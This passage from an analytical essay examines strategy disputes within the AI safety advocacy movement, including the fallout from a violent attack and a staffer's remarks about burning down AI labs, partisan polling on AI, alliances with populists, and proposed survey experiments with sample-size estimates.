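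In a separate case, the Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman little more than two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement. According to Transformer, clips had emerged of him telling a podcast audience that people should respond to the AI race by burning down the labs. The organisation said that such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

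It is unclear whether the attack reduced support for the cause. Some social media users celebrated it, but they are hardly typical of the public. Most Americans were still worried about AI in September 2026, so the attack did not make the worry disreputable, though other events that summer may have hidden a smaller effect. The experiments on extreme protest concern organised groups, and people may blame a movement less for the actions of one man who posted on its open server.

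*The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that organising makes violence less likely by giving angry people something useful to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have led to few attacks on oil executives. Leicht's argument implies that a larger movement would include more people nobody can control. Both could be true, since a movement might reduce the number of attacks while making each one easier to blame on everyone who shares its concerns.

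### Where the advice conflicts

The first disagreement is about whether people can tell the groups apart. The most relevant evidence is the Austrian experiment, in which moderates gained from a radical group's presence only when they publicly rejected its tactics. This supports making statements like PauseAI's rather than staying silent. But participants read about two separate groups, with no mention of a shared donor, and Leicht is mainly worried about officials and lobbyists, who look into such connections. Researchers could repeat the experiment with one added sentence about a shared donor, and run it on congressional staff as well as the public.

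The groups also differ on whether policy depends on elites or voters. Both sides can cite the 99 senators' vote as evidence, because it took place in an elite institution but politicians seem to have been responding to popular anger. Opinion polls cannot settle this, but records of who drafted a provision, who objected and which legislators changed their votes would be much more useful. If policy does depend on elites, Lundgren and Tallberg's finding is discouraging, since the people most like legislators in education and income cared least about putting safety first.

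How much time remains depends mostly on the technology, so communication experiments can't be used to estimate it. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, but Parliament took two decades to ban the slave trade and about three more to abolish slavery. *The current AI strategic landscape* raises the concern that there is no time for anything so slow. Public attention can grow faster. The nuclear freeze campaign went from a published proposal to one of the largest demonstrations in American history in just over two years, though the freeze never became policy.

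The last dispute is over alliances with populists of the left and right, such as Bernie Sanders and Bannon, who shared a stage in September 2026. Supporters hope that having champions in both parties will keep AI risk from becoming partisan, as climate change did. Politicians in the centre might instead dismiss the issue as cranky because those two agree on it.

Polls over time are the best evidence on partisan capture, and so far they disagree:

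| Subject | Difference between the parties | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about AI in daily life, 2025 | About equal | Anderson and Bishop |
| Whether government has done too little on AI | Almost none | ScienceBlog |
| Opinion of AI companies, 2024 to 2026 | From roughly none to large | The Washington Times |
| Beliefs about AI's economic effects | Follow party lines | Dolan |

The first figure comes from Anderson and Bishop (2025), *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, which also found that the parties differed on regulation. The second comes from a survey of 1,330 adults reported in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans have come to like AI companies more while Democrats have turned against them. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over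 artificial intelligence*, describes a study of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians. The researchers think politicians could easily exploit the divisions they found.

Advocates of a broader base want to campaign on jobs and the behaviour of AI companies, but the parties already differ on both. Such a campaign might recruit more people but become partisan sooner. It could avoid this by attacking the industry without sounding like one party. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed almost 6,200 Americans unattributed quotations about AI. About 44% agreed with Republican senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man", and 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's view that its builders must cultivate moral discernment. Only 32% agreed with investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation.

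Putting the names back would help test the alliance's effect on support. Researchers could randomly assign people to four groups and show them all the same warning, attributed to Sanders, to Bannon, to both or to nobody, then analyze self-described moderates separately. They would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 55%. Toscano and Stone's sample was almost large enough for the overall comparison, but a reliable result for moderates alone would require several times as many people.
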